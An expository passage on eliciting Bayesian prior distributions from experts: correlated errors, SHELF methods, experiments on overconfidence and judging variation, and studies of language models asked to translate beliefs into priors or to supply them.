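| Correlation between the errors | Width for the overall mean | Width for the difference between groups |
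|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 1 (fully shared) | 1.00 | 0 |

An expert's errors about two groups often have the same source, such as an unexpectedly busy season or an old figure for visits per customer. These shared errors do not cancel in the overall mean, as independent errors partly do, so the correlation makes the expert less sure of that mean. It also makes the expert more sure of the difference between the groups, because a shared error leaves that difference unchanged.

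Assuming independence is riskier with more groups. With ten equal groups and a width of 1 for each, the overall mean has a width of 0.32 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are fully shared. An analyst who assumes independence could therefore make the expert look about three times as certain just by splitting the customers into ten groups.

VeRDiCT's conditional question gives one way to find the correlation. A marketing expert might expect young customers to average 4 visits if the others average 8, and 5 if the others average 10. The slope is then 0.5, and so is the correlation if the priors for the two groups are equally wide. If both widths are 1, a slope of 1.5 would imply an impossible correlation of 1.5, so the expert would have to widen the prior for young customers or reduce the slope.

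### Asking about one quantity given another

SHELF has a fuller version of the conditional question, called the *extension method*. Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues used it at the drug company Novartis for fevipiprant, an asthma drug, in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest* (2021). Early trials had shown that fevipiprant reduced the number of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, in patients' sputum. There were no data yet on how much it reduced asthma attacks, which the large final trials would measure. Other drugs that lower eosinophils had reduced attacks, so the experts could judge fevipiprant's effect on attacks more easily if they knew its effect on eosinophils.

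The method starts with a distribution for the conditioning quantity, which can come from an expert or, as here, from data analysis. The early results implied a median reduction in eosinophils of 66 per cent, with an 80 per cent interval from 52 to 76. In a four-hour workshop, the facilitator asked five company experts to suppose that eosinophils fell by 65 per cent, chosen as a rounder number, and to judge the reduction in attacks.

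The experts followed SHELF's usual steps, except that each divided the plausible range into three equally likely parts instead of four. The group then agreed on a 30 per cent chance that attacks would fall by less than 25 per cent, a 50 per cent chance that they would fall by less than 35 per cent, and a 30 per cent chance that they would fall by more than 40 per cent. The fitted distribution was a beta distribution scaled to run from 0 to 70 per cent, with a median of 33.4 per cent and a 90 per cent interval from 11.9 to 55.8 per cent.

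The experts then gave only a median for each of four other reductions in eosinophils, in the order 50, 75, 60 and 70 per cent. This order made them think afresh about each answer. The software joined the medians with line segments on a logarithmic scale and rescaled the original beta distribution to follow them. This made the prior narrower at 50 per cent and wider at 75 per cent, which the experts accepted when they saw the curves. To get a prior for the reduction in attacks, the computer repeatedly drew a value for eosinophils and then a value for attacks given that draw.

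The five experts described a set of conditional distributions with one full elicitation and four extra medians. This assumes that the shape of the distribution doesn't change. Holzhauer and colleagues report that the judgements matched the final trial results well, though the experts had not seen them. That is encouraging, but the result covers only one drug, and two of the five experts belonged to its development team.

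Holzhauer and colleagues recommend the extension method when one quantity naturally leads to the other. With it, the marketing expert could first judge how many young customers will see the competitor's offer, and then judge their average visits for several values of that number. Subgroups often lack such an order. The effect of VRT on low-risk patients doesn't cause its effect on high-risk ones, so clinicians answering VeRDiCT's conditional question had to reason in a direction that may have felt arbitrary.

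For quantities without an order, SHELF has a *copula* method, which joins separately elicited priors into a joint distribution. Each pair needs one more judgement, the probability $c$ that both quantities will fall on the same side of their medians. The version in SHELF uses the correlation structure of a normal distribution, for which

$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(c - \tfrac12)\big).$$

If the marketing expert sees a two-in-three chance that the estimates for young and other customers will both be too high or both too low, the correlation is 0.5. Three groups require three such probabilities, which may be inconsistent. An expert might put $c$ at 86 per cent for students and young workers, 86 per cent for young workers and parents, and 50 per cent for students and parents. No joint distribution of this form has all three values. If the errors for students and parents each nearly always agree with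 the error for young workers, they must agree with each other more than half the time. The facilitator then has to ask the expert again.

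## Experiments on how well people judge variation and confidence

A facilitator who notices contradictory answers can ask again, but consistent answers may also be wrong. The marketing expert has to distinguish uncertainty about the average age from the variation in age between customers, judge how large that variation is, and say how far off each estimate might be. Psychologists have tested each of these skills, but rarely on experts predicting the effects of a real event.

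### Confusing variation with doubt about an average

Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020), in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, asked people recruited online to imagine competing against an equally skilled opponent at sliding a boulder across ice. Participants could rent a better boulder. Slides averaged 100 metres with the standard boulder and 104 with the better one, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres for each, so the better boulder would win 57 per cent of the time.

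Some participants saw a chart with 95 per cent *confidence intervals*, which show how precisely the average can be estimated from 1,000 slides and extended about 1 metre either side of it. Others saw 95 per cent *prediction intervals*, which cover 95 per cent of individual slides and extended 30 metres either side. Hofman and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,743 people who had passed an attention check. When the caption explained only the interval in the chart, people who saw confidence intervals gave the better boulder an 86 per cent chance of winning, on average, compared with 67 per cent for those who saw prediction intervals. An answer of 86 per cent would be right if individual slides had a standard deviation of only 2.6 metres. The difference between the groups was smaller, but still present, when captions described both intervals.

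In a second experiment, 1,830 people also drew the slides they expected by placing 100 balls in 20 bins for each boulder. They got the averages about right whichever chart they had seen. When the boulders differed by 4 metres, the drawings had an average standard deviation of about 11 metres among people who had seen confidence intervals, and about 17.5 metres among those who had seen prediction intervals or an animation of individual slides. Someone who mistook the confidence interval for the range of slides would have drawn a standard deviation of half a metre. Most people who saw confidence intervals evidently allowed for more variation than the intervals showed, but still too little.

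Experts make this error too. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments whose participants included medical professionals, professional data scientists and tenure-track faculty. They overestimated the effects of treatments when charts showed only the uncertainty about an average, and judged them more accurately when charts also showed how much individual outcomes vary.

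Both studies test how people read charts, not how they state priors. The marketing expert has no chart of a future campaign, but experts learn from charts of earlier events. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of the error bars in a year's articles in *Nature Methods*, which found that 49 per cent showed standard errors, 42 per cent showed standard deviations and 5 per cent had no explanation. Suppose a report on last year's campaign shows the average age of 400 customers with an error bar of one standard error. If the customers' ages have a standard deviation of 5 years, the standard error is a quarter of a year, and an expert who mistakes it for the standard deviation will state a spread that is 20 times too small.

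Bojke and colleagues warned of the opposite mistake, in which the expert reports variation between cases when the facilitator wants uncertainty about the average. Hofman and colleagues describe the closest evidence, an online study in which laypeople saw the summary statistics of an experiment and greatly overestimated how much its average would vary if researchers repeated it. They did better with an interactive chart that let them compare their expectation with the calculated answer. A facilitator could do the same by asking the expert to draw how the average age varied across past groups of 25 customers, then showing the real averages. None of these studies tested this kind of comparison with people who were about to state a prior.

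Written explanations seem to work less well. In an experiment reported in *Not a panacea*, medical students read research abstracts, some with added means, standard deviations and effect sizes. The additions did not systematically reduce the number of misconceptions. For one of the medical topics, at least 61 per cent of students inferred that a result mattered to patients simply because it was statistically significant. Defining the two spreads at the top of a questionnaire may therefore not be enough to stop respondents from confusing them.

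The distinction can be hard to apply even for someone who understands it. Soll, Palley and colleagues point out in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that most people think of a coin flip as one of many possible flips, although each flip is also a single event whose outcome depends on unmeasured forces. Similarly, the average age under a campaign is a single unknown number, but an expert who has seen ten similar campaigns may think of it as one of a series. If the averages in those campaigns differed by about 2 years, that variation, rather than the variation between customers, is a sensible starting point for the prior width.

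### Judging how much cases vary

The standard evidence that people judge variation badly is old. *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment* (Veen, Stoel and colleagues, 2017) repeats a conclusion from O'Hagan and co-authors' textbook that experts are poor at quantifying variances, which rests on studies by Hofstätter (1939), Lathrop (1967) and Beach and Scopp (1968). *Model of variability estimation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2019) describes the last two. Beach and Scopp's participants underestimated the variance of sets of digits, especially when it was large. Lathrop's participants judged the variation in sets of lines to be smaller when the lines were longer on average, but he did not report whether their judgements were correct. A 1984 review by Pollard concluded that people are not very good at the task, but also that some of the studies had flawed methods. These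 were judgements about lines and digits, so they provide little evidence about experts working in their own field.

Lathrop's result could still matter when an event changes both the mean and the spread, as the mixed book of prose and verse probably would. If the translator judges variation relative to the average, as Lathrop's participants seem to have done, he will understate the rise in the spread.

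Beach and Scopp's result suggests that people also underestimate changes in variability. Wickens and colleagues distinguish *bias*, a tendency to judge variability too low or too high, from *sensitivity*, how much the judgement rises when the true variability rises. Beach and Scopp's participants had reduced sensitivity. Suppose a person's judgements rise half as fast as the truth. They might correctly give a spread of 10 minutes for an ordinary book but only 12 for one whose pages really vary by 14. A test at 10 minutes would show no bias, yet the person would miss half the effect of the event.

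Memory may explain part of the underestimation. In five experiments by Kareev, Arnon and Horwitz-Zeliger (2002), summarised by Wickens and colleagues, people underestimated the variability of objects such as coloured cylinders, and those who could hold fewer items in working memory underestimated it more. Small samples tend to vary less than the population they come from. For example, the standard deviation of seven remembered cases, calculated as if they were the whole population, is on average about 11 per cent too small. But participants in a 2019 experiment by Witt, who watched a sequence of nine lines and judged straight away whether their directions varied a little or a lot, overestimated the variability by about 50 per cent. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks place different demands on memory. If so, an expert should look at records of past cases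 while judging the spread, instead of recalling them.

One experiment in Wickens and colleagues' laboratory tested whether people who predict an average well also judge the variation well. In it, 83 students saw an object start moving across a screen, like a ship or a hurricane on a map, and predicted its later position. They saw the true position after each guess, and over 20 rounds they came fairly close to the best possible accuracy. They then estimated the probability that the object would end up inside a circle on the screen. For circles near the centre of the true distribution, the average estimate was 40 per cent and the correct probability was 32 per cent.

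The students who predicted the position best were no better than the others at judging these probabilities (the correlation between the two skills was 0.07). In a harder version with 59 people, the paths curved or accelerated. Participants gave the central circle a 44 per cent chance when the true chance was 12 per cent, and the two skills were again unrelated. A facilitator therefore shouldn't assume that an analyst with a good record of predicting averages will also be good at predicting spreads.

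The experiments don't show as clearly that people underestimated how much the positions varied. Someone who imagined too tight a cluster would give too high a probability to circles at the centre and too low a probability to those far away. The students' answers were too high at every distance, so part of their error was in how they used probabilities. This error remained when 20 other people answered with a number of times out of 100. They also had feedback on their predictions of the position but not on their probabilities, so the comparison between the two skills was uneven.

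These answers are relevant to Alhussain and Oakley's question to the translator, because he too judged what share of cases would fall in a given interval. If he had said that 40 per cent of pages took up to 10 minutes longer than the average when the true share was 32 per cent, his answer would have implied a spread of 7.8 minutes instead of 10.9. The check on the quickest and slowest pages might have revealed the error, but nobody has tested how often it catches such errors.

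Telling people to concentrate on the variation does not seem to help. Herdener, Wickens and colleagues (2018), in *Attention Does Not Improve Impaired Understanding Of Variability In Spatial Prediction*, tried this with instructions and changes to the task, without success. Spahr (2020), in *Estimating variability across numeric and spatial information*, notes that for both numbers and paths, people's estimates of averages tend to be well calibrated, but their estimates of variability are biased or imprecise. Replacing a map with a list of figures is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

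### How often stated ranges hold the truth

Most research on confidence uses questions of fact. Moore and Healy (2008), in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, give the example of asking people for a range that they are 90 per cent sure contains the length of the Nile. Such ranges contain the right answer less than half of the time. This error, called overprecision, concerns the width of the prior, since the Nile has only one length and so there is no variation to judge.

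Professionals are also overconfident about their own subjects. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, to estimate ranges for quantities concerning the technology industry and the university. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower. These differences offset each other, leaving experts and novices about equally overconfident. Choosing a more knowledgeable expert should therefore improve the prior's location but not its calibration.

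Wickens and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Henrion and Fischhoff, who found that physicists also understated the uncertainty of their published values for constants such as the speed of light. The physicists were too sure of a single fixed number, though Wickens and colleagues list this as a case of underestimating variability. An expert can be too sure of the average age under a campaign in the same way.

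The share of ranges that contain the truth, the *hit rate*, shows how much wider a prior should have been. Suppose an expert's errors follow a normal distribution centred on the estimate, and the expert's 80 per cent ranges contain the truth only 40 per cent of the time. In a normal distribution, the middle 80 per cent extends 1.282 standard deviations either side of the centre and the middle 40 per cent extends 0.524. The same range therefore equals 1.282 stated widths and 0.524 true ones:

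$$1.282\, s_{\text{stated}} = 0.524\, s_{\text{true}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_{\text{true}} \approx 2.4\, s_{\text{stated}}.$$

Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40 per cent as wide as good calibration required, so they should have been 2.5 times as wide. That is about the same correction as for a 90 per cent range that contains the truth half of the time, which needs to be 2.4 times as wide.

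For the web shop's campaign, a prior with location 18 and width 1 gives an 80 per cent range of 16.7 to 19.3 years. If the marketing expert is as overprecise as the participants in these experiments, the width should be 2.4, which gives a range of 14.9 to 21.1 years. The prior would then have the same weight as 4 observed customers instead of 25. A narrow prior in the wrong place can also make the shop's software select the wrong event.

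However, a facilitator should not multiply every width by 2.4. Soll and Klayman found that overconfidence varied greatly with the subject and the form of the question, and differed between men and women. Most participants in such studies answered general questions without the training and feedback that a facilitator provides. Widening the prior is also the wrong correction for estimates that are regularly too high, such as the sales forecasts that managers had adjusted upwards.

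Inconsistent widths can also lower the hit rate, as Soll and Klayman showed, although they considered this a smaller problem than ranges that are too narrow overall. Suppose a person's 80 per cent ranges have the right width on average, but alternate between half and one and a half times that width. The narrow ranges contain the truth 48 per cent of the time and the wide ones 95 per cent, which averages 71 per cent. Widening all the ranges by the same factor would raise the hit rate but leave the inconsistency.

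The expert's own record is a better guide, and even a short one can reveal serious overprecision. If a well-calibrated expert gives ten 80 per cent ranges, the chance that four or fewer contain the true value is less than 1 per cent. Milder overprecision is harder to detect, because distinguishing a true hit rate of 68 per cent from one of 80 per cent takes roughly a hundred ranges, and few marketing experts will ever have given that many.

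### Other ways to ask for a range

The form of the question strongly affects how overconfident people are. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020) describes an experiment by Soll and Klayman that compared two ways of getting an 80 per cent range. In one, people gave the range directly. In the other, they gave a number they were 90 per cent sure was too low and, separately, one they were 90 per cent sure was too high. The two forms should produce the same range, but people were less overconfident when they gave the bounds separately. An essay co-written by Matthew Mandelkern cites hit rates of 39 per cent for the single question and 57 per cent for the separate bounds in a comparison of this kind.

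Another approach lets experts choose their own level of confidence. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then rated how confident they were that the range contained the truth. The hit rate was 68 per cent for 80 per cent ranges. The table gives the correction that each hit rate implies if the errors are normal and centred on the estimate.

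| Form of the question | Hit rate of 80% ranges | Prior width should be larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One range | 39% | 2.5 |
| Two separate bounds | 57% | 1.6 |
| Limits first, then the expert's own confidence | 68% | 1.3 |

The third row comes from a different study with different questions, and its average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points has a confidence interval from 3.5 to 20.3. The order of the last two rows therefore might not reflect a real difference between the forms. Even the best of the three forms gave priors that were somewhat too narrow.

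People can also judge an existing range instead of producing one. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) reports two experiments in which people either produced a range or estimated the probability that a given range contained the answer. It concludes that judging the ranges almost eliminated the overconfidence seen when people produced them. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, Teigen and Jørgensen found something similar when people judged their own ranges. Participants gave ranges meant to be 90 per cent certain for quantities such as the population of Spain. When asked how often such ranges would contain the answer, they gave much lower figures, such as 50 per cent.

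A facilitator can ask this second question in a few seconds. Suppose the marketing expert gives 16.4 to 19.6 years as a 90 per cent range for the average age, which implies a prior width of 1. If the expert then gives the average only an even chance of falling in that range, its ends are the quartiles of the prior and the width is 2.4. The second answer may be more accurate, because 90 per cent ranges usually contain the answer about half the time. But the students who watched moving objects were also judging regions someone else had chosen, and their probabilities were still too high. The remedy works well for questions of fact, but its value for judging how much cases vary is less certain.

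People may give narrow ranges because they anchor on their best guess, and SHELF removes that starting point by asking for the plausible range before the median. Asking for each bound separately may also help because, as Soll and Klayman suggested, people then search their memory twice and come up with more evidence. None of these experiments compared priors from experts who gave the range first with priors from experts who gave the best guess first.

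### Histograms that cover every possible value

The physicians in the nephrotic syndrome trial had a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, so they had to decide how many stickers to put on values they thought unlikely. In a dissertation, Haran tested a version of this method that used percentages instead of stickers. In the first experiment, the same people also gave 90 per cent ranges and 5th and 95th percentiles. Ranges calculated from the resulting histograms contained the true value significantly more often than those from either of the other methods. The histograms also did better in a second experiment, which varied the number of intervals and the range they covered.

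The usual explanation is that a full scale makes people consider outcomes they would otherwise have ignored. Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected instead that people feel obliged to put something in most of the intervals, even those they think impossible. This would widen the calculated range without making anyone less confident. In O'Hagan's question about Olympic medals, splitting one category in two raised the probability that people gave it, which fits this explanation.

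To separate the two explanations, Hu and Simmons measured everyone's confidence in the same way in their second study. They asked 583 American football fans to predict how many points a team would score in a coming game. The fans then filled in a histogram with eight intervals, gave a 90 per cent range, or did neither. Finally, all of them rated their confidence, estimated the chance that their prediction was within 5 points of the result, and chose between a guaranteed 20 cents and a bet that could pay 40 cents, depending on their prediction. If histograms made people more cautious, those who had filled one in should have been less confident and less willing to bet.

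In ten preregistered studies of sports results and other people's preferences, Hu and Simmons found that histograms sometimes had no effect and usually raised confidence, although they had expected to confirm that histograms help. It made no difference whether people gave their best guess before or after the histogram. Three of the studies tried ways of lowering confidence, all of which failed or backfired. Hu and Simmons think that distributing probabilities strengthens the beliefs people already hold. They also failed to replicate Haran and colleagues' finding that filling in histograms led people to give wider ranges on later questions.

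This challenge is serious for anyone who uses a histogram to make experts more humble. It matters less to a facilitator who only wants a prior of the right width, because a prior that is wider for the wrong reason may still be better calibrated. But the amount of widening depends on the printed scale. If an expert believes in a location of 18 and a width of 1, but spreads 10 per cent of the probability evenly over the whole scale to avoid leaving gaps, the prior width becomes 1.7 on a scale from 10 to 26 years. On a scale from 10 to 50, it becomes 5.2 and the location moves to 19.2. The facilitator should ask about any small, even scattering of chips before fitting a distribution.

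Hu and Simmons also give a reason for caution when comparing different people's widths. In the study of points scored, fans' ratings of their own confidence had a correlation of 0.28 with their willingness to bet. The width of the range had a correlation of only −0.05 when fans stated it directly and −0.11 when it came from a histogram, so fans with narrow ranges were hardly more willing to bet than fans with wide ones. If experts are similar, one who gives a width of 1 may not be much surer than a colleague who gives 2.

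Drawing helps people express a distribution they have in mind. Veen and colleagues report that Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) found laypeople's intuitions about probability distributions can become quite accurate with a graphical tool. The boulder experiment used the same kind of tool, and people who had seen the range of individual slides reproduced it fairly well. However, they had just seen the range they were asked to draw, whereas an expert predicting a new event has to know the distribution without being shown it.

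Tests on professionals have mostly examined how easy the methods are to use. In *Eliciting expert opinion for economic models*, Leal, Wordsworth et al. (2007) first tried several methods on colleagues and found the more complex ones difficult in practice. They then built a simpler computer tool with graphical feedback for cardiologists, geneticists and laboratory scientists, who estimated quantities needed to assess DNA testing for an inherited heart disease. Half of those approached responded. Their answers were logical and they generally found the tool easy to use, but this doesn't show that the estimates or their stated uncertainty were accurate.

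Zondervan-Zwijnenburg, van de Schoot-Hubeek and colleagues (2017), in *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, added a check on the drawing. Four behavioural scientists placed 20 stickers to show how strongly they thought intelligence and school performance were correlated among pupils at a Dutch special school. They then estimated in how many of 100 randomly chosen pairs of pupils the more intelligent one would also perform better. The facilitator converted their answers into correlations (60 out of 100 gives 0.31) and invited them to revise their stickers. This second question can expose a misunderstanding that a graph of the expert's own stickers would only reproduce. The session took 40 minutes, and the results on clarity and consistency were promising, though four people are too few to establish much.

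### The five-step procedure and its field test

Veen and colleagues designed their procedure for experts who cannot reliably state a whole distribution at once. It separates the estimate from the doubt about it:

1. The expert places digital chips on a grid to show the values that individual cases will take.
2. The software fits a distribution to the chips, and the expert accepts it or changes the chips. Its mean becomes the prior location.
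3. The expert gives a reasonable lower and upper bound for that mean.
4. The software draws the resulting prior, and the expert accepts it or changes the bounds.
5. The analyst uses the prior, for example by updating it with data.

The expert considers variation between cases in the first two steps and doubt about the average in the next two. Separating the two spreads is a sensible response to the confusion between them. Veen and colleagues did not compare this procedure with one that elicits everything together, so their study does not show how many mistakes it prevents.

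In a first test of the chips, nine university-trained adults answered a question about sport. All nine agreed that the fitted distribution represented their beliefs, but three said they had not understood what the chips meant in at least one version. An expert's approval of a graph is therefore weak evidence that the expert understood the question.

The second study is unusual because the experts described the distribution of a feature, as the marketing expert must. Four experts at a staffing company used the first two steps to predict contract hours, turnover and three other sales figures for a coming quarter. Veen and colleagues compared the answers with the company's budget and found them very similar. But 15 of the experts' 20 published standard deviations are below the budget's, and they are about 8 per cent lower on average. The budget is a forecast, and people at the company may have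 known its figures, so the comparison can't show whether either was right.

The third study tested the complete procedure against real results. After practising on their own teams, four regional directors of a large financial institution predicted the average turnover per professional across the country in the first quarter of 2016. The actual average was 2.29, in units that Veen and colleagues altered to protect the company's data. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides each error by the prior width.

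| Director | Prior location | Prior width | Error | Error in prior widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.09 | −0.14 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 0.07 | −0.13 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.97 | 0.11 | −0.32 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.35 | 0.11 | +0.06 | 0.5 |

Only one of the four directors' errors was smaller than one prior width, whereas well-calibrated normal priors would give about two or three. The typical error was 1.9 widths. Veen and colleagues emphasise the fourth director, whose prior overlapped closely with the result, but the best of four predictions will often look good. The directors were all predicting the same number, so an unexpectedly good quarter could have made several of them too low at once. Veen and colleagues also attach an uncertainty of 0.10 to the actual average. If that counts as another source of error, the typical error falls to 1.3 widths, and only the third director's prior looks clearly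 too narrow.

The software may have added to the overprecision. To turn the answers from step 3 into a distribution, it repeats the estimate 100 times and each bound 10 times, then fits a skewed normal distribution to these 120 values. If both bounds are a distance $d$ from the estimate, the variance is

$$\frac{20\,d^2}{120} = \frac{d^2}{6},$$

which puts each bound $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$ prior widths from the centre. The software thus treats the expert's "reasonable" bounds as a range that is almost 99 per cent certain. If such bounds really contained the truth 80 per cent of the time, the prior should be 1.9 times wider, which happens to be the size of the directors' typical error. The directors saw the curve and accepted it, but people have trouble telling a 95 per cent range from a 99 per cent one. Veen and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may prefer to ask for quantiles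 at this step, which would replace the software's assumption with the expert's own judgement.

The procedure also has the expert settle on an estimate before considering the bounds, which encourages anchoring. Veen and colleagues rely on the graph in step 4 to correct this. They recommend a larger study in which experts predict future data with several methods, which could show whether the graph works.

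## Language models asked to write or supply the prior

Veen and colleagues' software used a fixed rule to turn the directors' bounds into a prior. A *large language model*, a program such as ChatGPT that generates text after training on large amounts of it, can translate an expert's belief, stated in everyday words, into a prior. It can also supply the belief when there is no expert to ask, but then both the model's own estimate and its stated uncertainty have to be accurate.

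### Translating a belief from words

In August 2025, *LLM-BI* (Huang, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 on translating stated beliefs into priors. The task was to fit a straight line to 100 simulated data points, which requires priors for the line's intercept, its slope and the scatter of the points around it. The stated belief was that the intercept was probably around 0, but "could reasonably be as low as -25 or as high as 25".

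The location is clearly 0, but the speaker doesn't say how sure they are of the limits. If each limit lies $z$ widths from the centre, the width is $25/z$.

| Reading of "reasonably" | $z$ | Prior width | Chance of a value outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent sure | 1.96 | 12.8 | 5% |
| 80 per cent sure | 1.28 | 19.5 | 20% |
| Nothing outside is possible (uniform) | – | 14.4 | 0 |

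Gemini returned a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12.5, close to the 95 per cent reading. A speaker who meant 80 per cent would get a prior with 2.4 times the intended weight. The output contains only a distribution and its parameters, with no warning that the range could be read either way. Suppose the marketing expert said that the average age would be about 18 but could reasonably be 16 or 20. The 95 per cent reading would give a standard deviation of 1.0 years and a prior that counts for as much as 24 observed customers. The 80 per cent reading would give 1.6 years and the weight of 10 customers.

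In Huang's second experiment, Gemini wrote the whole statistical model from one description, in which the intercept could reasonably be "anywhere between -25 and 25". This time it returned the uniform distribution, which excludes any value outside that range, whatever the data.

The prior on the slope also varied between runs. The speaker strongly believed the slope was positive, guessed it was 1.5 or 2, and thought a value above 10 very unlikely. One run gave a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, under which the probability of a slope above 10 is less than one in a quadrillion. Another gave an exponential distribution with mean 2, under which that probability is about one in 150.

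The prior for the scatter was the only one that concerned a spread, and it fitted the stated belief worst. The speaker found a value around 15 plausible, but Gemini chose a half-normal distribution with scale 15, whose median is about 10. The prompt allowed only normal, half-normal, uniform and exponential distributions, so Gemini couldn't choose a lognormal centred near 15.

Huang concludes that the model can act as a reliable elicitation expert, because its priors led to almost the same posteriors as hand-written ones. But the hand-written prior for the intercept was eight times as wide as Gemini's, and the posterior mean still moved only from 0.98 to 0.83. With 100 data points, almost any prior would have led to similar posteriors, as Huang partly acknowledges.

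A model may return a wider prior than an expert's stated confidence suggests. In *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025), a companion paper that also used Gemini 2.5, the model returned a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 5 for someone "quite confident" that a coin is fair. This prior gives only a 47 per cent chance that the probability of heads lies between 40 and 60 per cent.

In another example from the same paper, Huang confuses the two meanings of spread. The text given to Gemini described waits between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, with shorter ones around 55 minutes and longer ones around 80. Gemini returned a mixture of two normal distributions with those means, weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and standard deviations of 6 minutes. This reasonably describes how individual waits vary, but Huang calls it a prior for the waiting time. The mixture's mean is 70 minutes, yet an analyst who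 used the mixture as a prior for the average wait would give less than a 5 per cent chance to an average between 68 and 72 minutes.

Huang suggests letting the model ask clarifying questions. The answer to "How sure are you that it lies between these limits?" would settle the width of the intercept's prior. The program could also show the speaker the quartiles of the fitted distribution, as a facilitator does. Neither paper reports asking anyone whether a translated prior matched their beliefs.

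### Models as experts on regression coefficients

Most studies of the second use are about *regression coefficients*. A coefficient is the change in an outcome when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same, such as the strength concrete gains from an extra kilogram of cement per cubic metre.

Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked three models for such priors in June 2025. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus (version 3, according to the reference list) and a small ChatGPT model, which appears in the paper as both o4-mini and 4o-mini. The priors were for two datasets, one relating heart disease to six features, such as age and cholesterol, and the other relating concrete strength to the concrete's age and seven ingredients. Each model had to propose a moderately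 informative set of priors and a weaker set, and give reasons for both.

All three models got the direction of every effect right in their moderate priors. To judge the widths as well, Riegler and colleagues measured the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between each prior and the estimate from the data alone. For a normal prior with location $m$ and width $s$, and a data estimate $m_d$ with standard error $s_d$, this is

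$$D = \ln\frac{s}{s_d} + \frac{s_d^2 + (m - m_d)^2}{2s^2} - \frac12.$$

The score is zero when the two distributions are identical. The first term penalises vague priors, and the second penalises narrow priors in the wrong place. A correctly centred prior ten times as wide as the data's estimate scores 1.8, while a prior as narrow as that estimate but centred five standard errors away scores 12.5. The table gives the average scores, where lower is better.

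| Model | Heart disease: moderate, weak | Concrete: moderate, weak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 2.15, 1.07 | 1.67, 2.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.04, 1.55 | 1.09, 2.37 |
| ChatGPT | 2.38, 4.19 | 22.50, 3.73 |

Neither the moderate nor the weak priors were reliably better. For heart disease, all three models assigned higher confidence (60 or 65 per cent) to their moderate priors, but Claude's and Gemini's weak priors scored better. For concrete, ChatGPT's moderate priors were far too narrow, and its weak priors were so wide that they added almost no information. ChatGPT and Gemini also centred their weak priors on zero, which discarded the directions they had given correctly elsewhere.

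The data are an imperfect way to judge the priors. In the heart dataset, 46 per cent of people had the disease, far more than in the general population, so a prior based on wider medical knowledge could differ from these data without being wrong. None of the priors improved predictions significantly, which is unsurprising with so much data.

### An audit with hidden names and new data

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested priors from language models on small samples, where a prior matters more. Their November 2026 audit used Claude Opus 4.7 and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each model received a description of a dataset and its features, then gave a location and width for each coefficient's prior. Zou and Liu combined these priors with as few as 20 cases to predict the rest, and repeated this over 100 random splits for most datasets.

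They compared the results with priors centred on zero, which assume that a feature has no effect until the data show one. Some of these priors also take their width from the data, which makes them much stronger baselines than a flat prior. The table shows the change in prediction error relative to the best zero-centred prior, with 20 cases. The last three rows use a different error measure, suited to yes-or-no outcomes.

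| Dataset | Model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −5.8% |
| California house prices, partly simulated | Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.8% (could be chance) |
| California house prices, real | Claude Opus 4.7 | +25% |
| Breast cancer | Claude Opus 4.7 | −11.5% |
| Breast cancer | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.9% |
| Simulated data with random coefficients | Claude Opus 4.7 | +15.1% |

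A few extreme houses caused the poor result for the real California data. Among houses within the range of the 20 training cases, Claude's prior was about 3 per cent more accurate than any prior centred on zero. The random coefficients were a deliberate trap, since no knowledge of the world could help predict them. On 18 further datasets chosen by a rule fixed in advance, Gemini's priors clearly helped on six, by 2 to 7 per cent, and seriously hurt on four, by 9 to 57 per cent. Gains usually shrank as data accumulated. For example, the New York gain was 2.2 per cent with 50 cases and had disappeared by 100.

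To find out where the benefit came from, Zou and Liu replaced the feature names with labels such as "feature_1" and removed the descriptions. Claude returned a location of 0 and a width of 1 for every coefficient, and Gemini returned locations at or near 0. The useful information therefore came from the names. But this control doesn't show whether the models used general knowledge of house prices or memorized published analyses of the same dataset.

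Two other tests examined whether Gemini was relying on memory. The New York data covered 1,434 sales between 20 May and 30 June 2026, after the models' training, so Gemini could not have memorised them. It could still have learned from its training how house prices usually behave. Zou and Liu also wrote three problems based on formulas from physics and economics, describing the settings without giving the formulas and adding irrelevant variables. Gemini gave the right sign for every relevant variable and exactly zero for every irrelevant one, but its magnitudes were inaccurate.

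The widths were unreliable here too. Depending on the dataset, the models' 95 per cent ranges contained between 10 and 100 per cent of the true coefficients. Zou and Liu therefore tried keeping the model's location and choosing the width that maximises the marginal likelihood. For a single mean, this gives the best width derived for the web shop. On the random coefficients, this method cut the harm to about a quarter of its previous size. When the model's location was good, its own width did slightly better than the chosen one.

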